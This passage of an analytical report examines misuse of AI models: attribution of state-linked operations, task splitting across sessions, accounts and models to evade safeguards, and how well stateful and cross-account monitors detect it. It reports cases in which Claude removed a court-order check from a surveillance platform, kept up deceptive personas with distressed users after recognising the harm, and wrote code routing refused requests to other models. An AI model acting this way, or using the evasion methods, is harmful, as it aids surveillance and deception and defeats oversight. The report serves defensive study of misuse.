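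Anthropic banned the accounts and says it is using the failures to inform its safeguards and model training. Accounts in two of the three cases used the same commercial VPN exit point, which may help Anthropic find related accounts. But the offices still have their staff, database and manual, and could adapt the manual to another model.

In Mali, the product remained fully intact after the ban. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service, a case Anthropic tracks as GTG-50027. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption. Malian law requires a court order for some of these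 records, but at the subscriber's request, Claude removed the court-order check from the component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number.

The platform runs on the agency's own premises with local models. Claude designed and wrote software for it but did not analyse the intercepted calls, so banning the consultant stopped further engineering work but left the finished system in place. Screening could have helped only while the consultant was building the platform. Human rights groups have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, so the missing safeguard matters in practice as well as in law.

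In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account used to build a system for sorting social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. The company linked the account to S2T, a commercial intelligence vendor. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages of S2T's surveillance system on real targets. A ban at the pilot stage can prevent harm that a ban a few months later could not, although the vendor may finish the product with another model. Anthropic banned two Iranian surveillance units only after they had put some of their tools into use.

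### How firm the attributions are

Companies attribute operations with very different degrees of confidence.

| Operation | Who the company thinks was responsible | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage | Chinese state-sponsored group | High |
| GTG-84002, a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | High |
| GTG-14022, monitoring of Chinese dissidents | Contractor for Chinese government clients | Medium |
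| GTG-14010, recruitment of informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Contractor for Chinese state security | Low |
| "Dark Clark" | Operators in Russia, with a possible link to a known network | No specific agency named |
| "Bogus Bylines" | Operators in Iran who resemble a commercial contractor | No specific organisation named |

A company may be confident about which country an operation comes from but much less confident about who employs the operator. In the Uyghur case, the targets matched the priorities of Chinese state security and the user worked in Chinese, but a contractor and a government officer could leave almost the same traces. The distinction matters for diplomacy and sanctions, but much less for deciding whether to ban the account.

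Users often supply the best evidence themselves. Iranian propagandists whom Anthropic banned had used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but they repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude. They had little reason to lie to software they were using as an office assistant. But a contractor might exaggerate its government connections in a sales document, or a unit its achievements in a report to its superiors, so investigators look for traces elsewhere. The Takaichi hashtag was useful because it was rare and awkwardly worded in Japanese, so unrelated people were unlikely to have invented it.

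Overlap between operations is weaker evidence. OpenAI suspected that "Dark Clark" belonged to Politology, the former Wagner influence branch behind the Bangui radio operation. The operators had asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, and had claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But the operators are known to have claimed credit for other people's work, so they may have either been part of Politology or envied it, and OpenAI did not settle the question. A Chinese operation that OpenAI calls "Tech and Tariffs" shared images with an earlier one, but OpenAI judged the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

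Technical skill used to help investigators separate spy agencies from amateurs, but Anthropic no longer considers it a reliable sign. A group it tracks as GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations, found previously unknown flaws in security products and gathered material that matched state intelligence priorities. Two of its members were undergraduates in China's Hunan province. The group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which one would not expect of a Chinese spy agency. It may have worked for the state, hoped to work for it, or practised on whatever targets it could reach.

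Outsiders have confirmed parts of several cases. In July 2026, the research project All Eyes on Wagner published subscription invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude, but it did not establish a link to "Dark Clark". The S2T system closely matched a product brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found in leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI also both found Chinese users targeting the dissident Li Ying, who runs an account known as "Teacher Li". Anthropic's user was monitoring the account, and the person in OpenAI's February case described efforts to harass him. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a third case, in which ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him.

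The fullest independent check concerns the Burke Institute. Fortune (2026) contacted an author listed on its website who had not known the site was using her name, and found that other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. CFR reports that UNICEF denied the site's claim that it was a partner. In an unsigned statement, the institute rejected the accusation that it was not a legitimate think tank, but it did not address UNICEF's denial. These checks make it very likely that the institute was deceptive, but they don't show who in Russia was behind the accounts. For that, readers have to trust OpenAI's account data, which outsiders can't inspect.

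### How much AI adds to an operation

Companies seem to disagree about how much state-linked groups gain from AI. In October, OpenAI (2025) reported that the cyber activity it had disrupted followed well-known patterns, with attackers adding AI to old methods to move faster. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it described.

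The two claims are compatible, because the first is mainly about methods and the second about labour. Anthropic agrees that the attacks relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and that none depended on an entirely new technique. But they needed fewer people. The gain can also go beyond speed. In a single month, one of GTG-10007's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment. Looking for such flaws is an old method, but few groups previously had the resources to do it continuously.

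The evidence on state-linked cases doesn't show that AI now runs whole operations, though some tasks did run without people. GTG-10007 used 13 agents to collect documents on a schedule, and GTG-20006 used automatic jobs to copy files from victims' cloud storage. But Anthropic says that people remained heavily involved in choosing targets and reviewing results, and that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Automation lets a group attack more targets at lower cost, but it doesn't necessarily make any single attack worse.

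The two companies' evidence is also hard to compare directly. Their reports were published eleven months apart, and models improved a great deal in that time. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases, so what is true of most of them may not be true of most misuse. Nobody has measured how the same groups would have performed without AI, so Anthropic's estimates of "uplift" (the extra speed, scale and depth that a group gains from AI) are investigators' judgements.

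The older view has held up better for influence operations. A year after its 2025 report, OpenAI still found that "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI had made some of the work easier. One reason is that these operations seldom lacked text. In a case linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, a user generated seven tweets from one prompt, and six different X accounts each posted one. The most successful tweet, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views. The least successful, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. Audience size probably explains most of that gap, though differences in wording might explain a little.

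AI does seem to help propagandists write in a second language. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, told NPR that it had helped the Iranian operators write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. Editors may now find it harder to spot a foreign propagandist by clumsy prose. Still, propagandists placed articles under false names long before ChatGPT. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns change public opinion.

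If AI mainly supplies labour, a ban should hurt an espionage group more than a propaganda office. The espionage group GTG-20006 had built its routine around agents that rebuilt its tools, so it would have to replace those agents or hire programmers, while the operators of "Dark Clark" would only have to write their own reports.

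## Work split across sessions, accounts and models

Bans remove accounts and classifiers stop requests, but a determined operator can use many accounts and send many requests. Through task splitting, they can spread a harmful project over separate sessions, accounts or companies' models. Some projects are split without any obvious attempt to hide them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of the person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to build a bomb.

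Suppose a project takes 40 requests, each request has a 5% chance of raising a flag, and three flags on an account trigger a review. If one account sends all 40, the chance of a review is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ − 40 × 0.05 × 0.95³⁹ − 780 × 0.05² × 0.95³⁸ ≈ 32%

where the three subtracted terms are the chances of no flags, exactly one and exactly two. Now suppose the operator spreads the work evenly over eight accounts that the company can't link. Each account sends five requests and has about a 0.1% chance of collecting three flags, so the chance that any of the eight comes up for review is about 0.9%. If the company links all eight accounts, it can add up their flags, and the chance returns to 32%. Even partial links help: if the company recognises two groups of four, the chance is about 15%.

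Lowering the threshold to one flag would raise the chance of a review to 87%, no matter how many accounts the operator used. But it would also raise the monthly chance of a review from 8% to 63% for an innocent programmer who sends a thousand requests a month and averages one false alarm. The calculation also assumes that flags occur independently. A classifier that misses one part of a project may well miss similar parts, so some projects would be harder to catch than calculated and others easier.

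### Splitting across sessions

GTG-87001, Anthropic's name for the cell in northern Yemen that test-fired a rocket, had three weapons programmes: the rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The cell used Claude Code in place of software engineers, with one instance writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. It hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Some tasks, such as adapting an open-source autopilot, could also have belonged to a civilian drone project.

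Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. A high block rate gives less protection than it suggests against a patient group, because the group keeps every answer it gets and can build on it in the next session. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. But the cell had already built an offline simulation toolkit that doesn't need Claude, so the ban could not undo all of the help Claude had given.

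AI personas on the deceptive dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built a benchmark, *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*, to measure how much splitting work helps an attacker and how well a defender can detect it. Existing test questions were poorly suited to this because weak models could answer them or safety-trained models didn't refuse them. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write more dangerous versions of existing multiple-choice questions. They kept a question if strong models agreed on its answer, safety-trained models refused it and weak models usually got it wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

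The attacker in the study uses a weak model without safeguards to divide each question into innocuous parts, send them to a strong model and combine the replies. When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. Splitting raised the figure to 50.6%, while the best of four jailbreak methods reached 18.7%. The advantage was smaller or absent on models that refused less. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting.

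A standard detector that read one prompt at a time had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

They then tried stateful monitoring, which remembers earlier requests and judges them together. From a history of up to 400 prompts per user, their system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious and had a language model assess them as a group. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller model that the researchers had trained on such attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Memory therefore seems to help much more when the judge is capable enough to connect the requests.

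The test is a limited guide to live traffic for three reasons. The researchers assumed that the company could trace every request to the right user. They also used a fifth of the attack data to train the model that scored individual prompts, so an unfamiliar attack would probably be harder to detect. Even with the memory, large amounts of harmless filler caused many more false positives.

Isak and Dressman tested how much models' own refusals help, using nine models and two harmful scenarios. Among failed attacks, refusals became less common as the researchers split the same requests across several messages and then across several sessions. Attacks split across sessions succeeded 37.4% of the time on average, but for some models splitting made no meaningful difference. A company can't assume that a model that refuses a whole project will also refuse its parts, or that splitting works equally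 well on every model.

Detecting a split project is of limited use if the harm has already been done. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work, including sequential monitors that reassess a conversation as it grows. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at the first message would interrupt work that is not yet harmful, and a flag at message 71 would come too late. The researchers therefore credited a monitor only if its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal.

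The monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful from harmless runs well, with an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks. But every monitor did poorly at flagging split tasks at the right time, even though the correct window was typically ten messages long. The researchers let monitors flag up to 10% of harmless runs, far more than a company could tolerate if each flag stopped a customer's work. A monitor with a high AUC may be good enough to choose which accounts to review afterwards, but not to stop an agent before it sends the passwords.

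### Splitting across accounts

The Russian freelancers in GTG-27005 were building software that let a drone in an attack swarm select a target, which could be a person, and order the detonation without human approval. They apparently kept this work in one of their nine accounts and used the other eight only for ordinary work, so linking the accounts would not have made the weapons work easier to spot. A system that averaged suspicion across all nine might even have missed it. The accounts were also months old when the weapons work began in May 2026, so extra scrutiny of new accounts would not have caught it.

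Other groups divide the harmful work itself among accounts. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues described a cluster of Korean-language ChatGPT accounts that each concentrated on a narrow task, such as converting a browser extension or configuring a private network. Many of these tasks have innocent uses, but together with phishing drafts and code for stealing passwords, they resembled the development of a hacking campaign. Activity in the cluster also overlapped with a security firm's report on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions.

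The largest known account networks exist for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is normal when the owner of the original model agrees to it, but Anthropic objects to covert campaigns that copy Claude's abilities without permission. It warns that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. A distilled model could therefore help with misuse that Claude would refuse.

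Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign between May and July 2026. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 each. Few people send a chatbot that many requests, although some businesses' software does. The requests also contained the same prompt, which gave investigators a way to connect the accounts.

The relay that carried requests for Moonshot was much less conspicuous. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days, but fewer than six per account per day. The requests came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model, so they were as varied as requests from any group of real users.

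### Resellers and stolen keys

A reseller relay is an unauthorised service that passes many customers' requests through accounts it controls. It mixes many people's work in one account and may also spread one customer's work over several. Anthropic found a relay with more than a dozen customers who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used it for about an hour to draft a grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. A reviewer who summarised the whole account might easily have overlooked that hour.

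Criminals also steal API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. A thief can resell a key or use it to run an attack at the customer's expense. The activity appears under the name of a legitimate customer, which helps hide the thief. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

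Stolen keys complicate a company's response. Cancelling a stolen key cuts off the attacker but may also interrupt the owner's service, and banning the owner would punish a victim. The company also has to persuade the owner to find the leak, or the next key may be stolen too. Some sellers of cheap access also steal from their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted Claude access, secretly supplied a different model, and installed software that stole buyers' Claude credentials to sell to other resellers.

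### Monitors that compare accounts

If account details don't reveal who is working together, a company can still look for related requests. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a system that does this while the requests are arriving:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the request and its context into an embedding and assigns it to clusters of similar activity from all users.
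3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries.
4. If the new request looks suspicious, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to block the request.

Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every past conversation. The system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic because it seldom runs the last step.

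The researchers tested the system on attacks that split difficult security exercises among many agents and hid the pieces in harmless traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it.

| Harmless traffic, relative to attack traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
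| 10 times | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Looking across accounts helped in both tests, and the researchers found it also caught attacks about 30% earlier. But both monitors caught fewer attacks in the larger test, and real traffic would contain far more harmless conversations for every attack. A false positive rate of 1.47% is also high, since it would mean about 400 wrongful blocks in a test with 27,200 harmless conversations. The harmless traffic came from coding agents and web chats, so the results are weak evidence of how often the system would block penetration testers.

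Six people who knew how the system worked spent two months trying to defeat it. Unexpectedly, it often caught their ordinary jailbreaks as well as their split attacks. Attackers tend to reuse variations of the same attempt, so switching accounts did not necessarily hide them. But the researchers concluded that stateful monitoring doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the parts can still complete some of the work.

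Other researchers have tried to do without reliable accounts. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a defence for traffic that a company can't trace to users, and *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes retrieving related requests from a large store before classifying a new one. Both methods work only if similarity between requests is a useful guide to who is working together.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that similarity can't show whether accounts belong to the same attacker. Suppose three accounts each ask for one component of a program. They may belong to three strangers with separate projects, or to one attacker who will combine the answers elsewhere. If the requests and account details are the same in both cases, any monitor that relies on them must treat both cases the same way, so it can stop the attacker only by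 also blocking the strangers. A better classifier doesn't help, because the requests and account details don't show who receives the answers.

The researchers tested this with 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same components. They first considered an ideal defender who knew exactly what every request could contribute to an attack. This defender could stop every attacker who made only one attempt while blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests, provided that harmless users returned under recognisable accounts. If everyone arrived under a new identity, the defender had to block 17.5% of the harmless requests to stop every attack.

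Practical defences did much worse. The researchers allowed them to block at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On unfamiliar kinds of tasks, every defence that stayed within those limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt, and 100% once attackers could retry. These defences included adaptations of *TwinGate* and of Brown and colleagues' clustering system.

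The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid attacks among conversations that were mostly about something else, so the parts of an attack had more in common with each other than with the background. Sun and colleagues added harmless users who wanted the same things as the attackers, to remove that difference. Real traffic probably falls between the two, and closer to Sun and colleagues' harder test in fields such as security, where many professionals ask for what an attacker needs.

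Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied the same problem for distillation, using real chat logs. Harmless users also act together, for instance when students have the same homework or a company's programs send requests from several accounts. A monitor can recognise a campaign only if it stands out more than the most unusual harmless group that week. If a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the company accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, then

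detection rate ≤ α / π

If such a group is present in 20% of weeks, a monitor that sees only the requests and raises false alarms in 1% of weeks could detect the campaign at most 5% of the time.

Khilar then spread simulated campaigns over 50 accounts, each no busier than a typical user. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of them, while monitors that looked for accounts acting together caught straightforward campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But campaign accounts made up 14–50% of all accounts in those tests. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use, and 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. The monitors also couldn't tell distillation from a customer testing a model with a standard set of questions from several accounts.

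Campaigns that evaded all of these monitors gave the copied model at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did, because requests that look natural teach it less. That finding comes from one small model and one mathematics test. It may not apply to relays, which have plenty of real users' requests and don't need to imitate them. Khilar did not simulate a relay, but the formula implies that a monitor would have little evidence for detecting one whose traffic is statistically the same as that of ordinary users.

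Another approach makes extra accounts less useful. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes linking the randomness in a model's answers across accounts. Each user still gets answers with the same probabilities, but similar questions from different accounts get related answers, so a distiller learns less from each additional account. This would hinder someone copying a model but not the Yemeni cell, which needed working code rather than a large variety of answers.

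### Splitting across models

An operator can also take a refused request to another company. The platform behind the blocked chikungunya request did this automatically. Its developers knew that scientists disliked Claude's refusals, so they built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. The platform also hid its requests behind a service with zero data retention.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and warned the affected AI companies and government authorities. These measures do not seem to have interrupted the project for long. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. A later version sent biology requests to more permissive models, and its developers tested that it no longer sent Claude requests that Claude would refuse. Claude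 wrote much of the code for this because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

A user who moves to another model may still get less useful help. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help. If so, the safeguards substantially limited the help the researcher got, even though they didn't stop the research or reveal whether its purpose was harmful.

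The outcome is worse when the alternative model is just as capable. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, but its safeguards degraded the results. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. One company's restrictions can therefore move the most serious misuse to a competitor without reducing it much.

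Some operators use several models even when no model has refused their requests. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues described Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and also asked it about further automation with DeepSeek. In February 2026, Nimmo and colleagues noted that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. A Chinese developer of software for suppressing air defences used Claude alongside a model on an internal network, where no outside company could monitor it.

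Work can also be split unevenly between models. In the tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, an open-weight model solved none of the difficult security exercises by itself, but solved 37–40% when it could delegate parts to a stronger commercial model. Only the open-weight model was given the overall aim. The stronger model's provider would have seen a series of ordinary engineering tasks.

### Banning organisations and sharing signals

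Anthropic's practice of banning the organisation behind a network makes sense when accounts are easy to replace. Khilar's results offer some support for it. When one of the monitors raised an alarm, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but these were only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. If investigators already knew 30% of the campaign's accounts, comparing other accounts with those could reveal 96–100% of the campaign. That result assumed ideal thresholds and a known campaign size, so a company would probably find fewer.

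Group bans also multiply mistakes. If investigators link 5,000 accounts to an organisation and 99% of the links are correct, they will ban 50 unrelated customers. It may also be unclear which organisation an account belongs to. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same proxy services. A careful AI company might immediately ban the accounts with strong links and require the holders of the others to verify their identity.

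Even a correct group ban doesn't keep an organisation out for good. The biology platform's operator came back under new identities, and Alibaba had a second pool of accounts ready when it lost the first. But returning takes time and money, especially if the organisation has to replace thousands of accounts, and the organisation may repeat habits that investigators now recognise. How much this deters an operator depends largely on the price of a new identity.

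Sharing signals could help companies detect projects split across their models. If the 40-request project were spread evenly over four companies, each with the same three-flag threshold, the chance that at least one would review the user would be about 4.5%. If the companies pooled their flags and recognised the user as the same person, the chance would return to 32%.

However, pooling every flag would be a mistake. A programmer who sent a thousand harmless requests a month to each of the four companies would average four false alarms a month. The chance of reaching three flags would rise from 8% at one company to 76% across all four. Companies would also have to tell their competitors about many customers who had done nothing wrong.

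Sharing information about confirmed cases avoids most of these drawbacks and has helped companies identify related activity. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z". The following year, Anthropic published a report on an operation it had disrupted, and the details allowed OpenAI to link that operation to the actor behind A2Z. In another case, outside reports said that the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had also sent phishing messages. A single match like this can justify a closer look at an account that has no flags.

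This approach is slow because a company has to detect and investigate an operation before it can warn anyone, and the operator may spend weeks working elsewhere in the meantime. If each company sees only a part that looks harmless, the operation may never become a confirmed case. Sharing leads sooner would reduce the delay, but leads are wrong more often than confirmed cases are, so a company that receives one should investigate the account itself before banning it.

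## Whether a user's purpose can be inferred

After investigators have linked a user's accounts and collected the relevant conversations, they still have to decide what the user was trying to do. Intent-based rules depend on their ability to do this. There is a simple argument that they can't, and it is correct but incomplete.

### The argument from identical words

Suppose an administrator and an intruder ask for the network scanning script in exactly the same words. Anyone who reads only those words, whether a classifier or an experienced investigator, has to reach the same conclusion about both users. In terms of odds,

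odds of malice after reading = odds before × P(words | malicious) / P(words | honest)

where the two probabilities are the chances that a malicious user and an honest user would send those words. If they are equal, the ratio is 1 and reading the request tells the company nothing.

A request usually gives some evidence of the user's purpose. Intruders ask for exploits more often than ordinary customers do, so a request for one raises the odds of malice. But the request alone can't raise the probability of malice above the share of malicious users among the people who send it. If nine in ten people who ask for a certain exploit are security staff, that probability is at most one in ten, however closely a reader studies the request.

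Asking users to state their purpose doesn't help for long, because they can easily invent one. Suppose 60% of honest security testers mention their client's permission and only 10% of intruders claim to have it. The odds that a user who makes this claim is malicious are then a sixth of what they were before. Once intruders notice that claiming permission gets them better answers, more of them will do it, and the claim will lose its value as evidence. The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 had already told Claude that it was a security firm testing defences.

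### What context can add

The usual reply to doubts about inferring a user's purpose is that a company has more evidence than a single request. It may know which network a requested script is for, what the account asked earlier, what the user did with the answer, and where the user works. Two users who send the same request will usually differ in some of these respects.

Two users with identical histories are as hard to tell apart as two users with identical requests, so a sceptic can object to inferring purpose from a user's whole history as well as from a single request. The disagreement is therefore about how often honest and malicious users have matching histories, which varies by subject.

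Whether a user's purpose can be inferred depends largely on what the harmful project requires. An intruder can lie about their employer, but to steal from a bank's network they must at some point attack the bank's machines. The attack is better evidence of their purpose than anything they say about themselves, because they can't skip it without giving up the project. They can, however, keep it from the model by doing that part of the work elsewhere.

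### Three cases in which requests looked ordinary

The operator of the network of deceptive dating apps (GTG-15001) instructed its AI personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. A companion app might use similar instructions to keep a character believable to users who know it is a machine, so Anthropic could not have spotted the deception from any single exchange.

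The evidence outside the conversations was much clearer, because it showed two practices that an honest companion service would not need. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and developer documentation described a control that became active only while an app store was reviewing the app. The studio also mixed real people into the feed, about one for every three personas, and paid them to make video calls that would convince users the app was genuine.

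In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which people disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude continued in character. Better inference would not have helped in those exchanges, because Claude had already identified the problem.

In the procurement case (GTG-27006), a manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. The goods included German magnetometers (which measure magnetic fields), several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and aircrew oxygen systems. The manager said the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work. Anthropic concedes that each request seemed mundane, and an honest buyer would have sent many of the same ones.

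But the manager also had to explain the plan to a director. In briefings written with Claude, the manager described it as a way to evade European trade controls, acknowledged that direct supply was blocked, and called the transit country a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". These statements come close to a confession, but a more careful manager would have written the briefings without Claude, leaving investigators with only a chain of intermediaries and some evasive emails, which is much weaker evidence. Even with the briefings, Anthropic could not confirm that every order was for a government or defence customer, so the intent to evade controls was clearer than the military purpose.

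The Iranian case (GTG-34007) involved 16 accounts in two units, one of which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for the software that made the profiling possible. Some of that software would have looked ordinary. One unit had Claude build a web interface for a case management system, a common programming job, but each file recorded a person's beliefs and criminal record and had a tab marked "action".

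Hidden intent can't explain all of these failures. The other unit used Claude to build a phishing page to steal national identity numbers and a browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks while disguised as a prayer-times utility. Few honest projects need either, so Claude should have refused based on the requests alone, unless the unit had split them into innocuous-looking requests.

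### Biology projects that may have been harmless

In these three cases, a fuller record made the user's purpose clearer. That did not happen with the poxvirus, venom and toxin projects.

The poxvirus application was for research to identify viral genes that shut down one of the body's antiviral defences, and to confirm that deleting such a gene weakens the virus in mice. Someone making a vaccine could use the results to decide which gene to remove, and someone making a weapon could use them to decide which gene to keep, strengthen or transfer to another virus. The classifiers let the work through partly because the application was explicitly about weakening the virus, but either person could have written it.

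Anthropic's evidence about the other two projects was just as ambiguous. Both had state support, and the venom researchers had cited articles on the dual-use nature of protein design. A responsible scientist would read those articles, and so might someone who hoped to misuse the work. The toxin researcher's request to keep descriptions vague looks worse. It is evidence of a wish to avoid scrutiny, but honest scientists may have the same wish. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that some researchers affected by US research security policy reworded their titles and abstracts in less politically sensitive terms and continued the same work.

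Anthropic's conclusion that "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user" seems right for biology. Projects to find painkillers and paralysing agents can use the same catalogue of molecules, the same software and many of the same experiments. The projects may differ only once someone makes a large quantity of an agent or works on a way to spread it, and a user can do both without a chatbot.

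Even perfect knowledge of a user's intentions would not reveal every malicious use, because users may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If such a scientist used Claude, their intentions would be honest, and the company would have to learn the programme's purpose from another source.

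Still, a company can learn something useful even when it can't reliably identify intent. In the chikungunya case, the combination of the proposed research and a military institute justified an investigation, though neither proved that anyone wanted a weapon.

### Cyber attacks and influence operations

A cyber attack needs a victim who has not agreed to it, so the user's intent usually becomes clearer as the attack proceeds. There are few innocent reasons to sort through stolen mailboxes or run commands on a ministry's servers, and investigators can often check them with the system's owner.

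The early stages of a cyberattack are more like biology, because a researcher and an intruder may write the same exploit and test it on the same equipment in their own laboratories. Most of the banned attackers Guru and colleagues studied used Claude to prepare for attacks, so much of the misuse seems to happen before a victim appears in the record, if one ever does.

How easily one Iranian developer's purpose could be inferred depended on how the requests were phrased. The developer (GTG-30006) was building tools to spy on people in Iran, including a fake antivirus login page that sent passwords to the messaging service Telegram, and web pages designed to serve malware only to visitors with Iranian addresses. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work into ordinary web development tasks and spread it over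 later, smaller sessions, which left less evidence of the purpose in each request.

A history of honest work can mislead investigators. An attacker linked to the data-theft group ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a reviewer who checked for bounty payments would have found real evidence of legitimate security work.

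An influence operation's purpose tends to show in the operator's own words, because the operator has to describe the deceit to get the model to produce it. In GTG-54006, one person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to generate false stories in favour of the Awami League, a party then out of power. The program that sent the requests was named "fake_news_3.py", and internal messages included the line "no one knows the news is fake". In a case tied to Russian state media, a user told Claude to drop its warnings that certain claims were unverified and present everything as confirmed. The Bangui radio station's stories read like ordinary journalism, so their purpose was clearer from the instructions used to produce them.

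Political writing without such instructions is much harder to judge. A sincere supporter and a paid propagandist can ask for the same article praising a minister. The difference is who is paying and whether they are hiding it, and neither has to appear in the request.

Anthropic's conclusion therefore applies to the early stages of cyber work and to much ordinary political writing, but not to most complete operations. Its published cases probably make intent look easier to infer than it is, since they include only people it caught, some of whom were very careless. Anthropic itself observes that actors who openly state malicious intent are often less sophisticated, so a method that depends on such statements will work best on people who do the least to hide their purpose.

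### Experiments on how models judge intent

In these cases, investigators had access to whole accounts. Researchers have mostly tested whether a model can respond sensibly to a user's purpose from a single request or a short conversation, which is harder.

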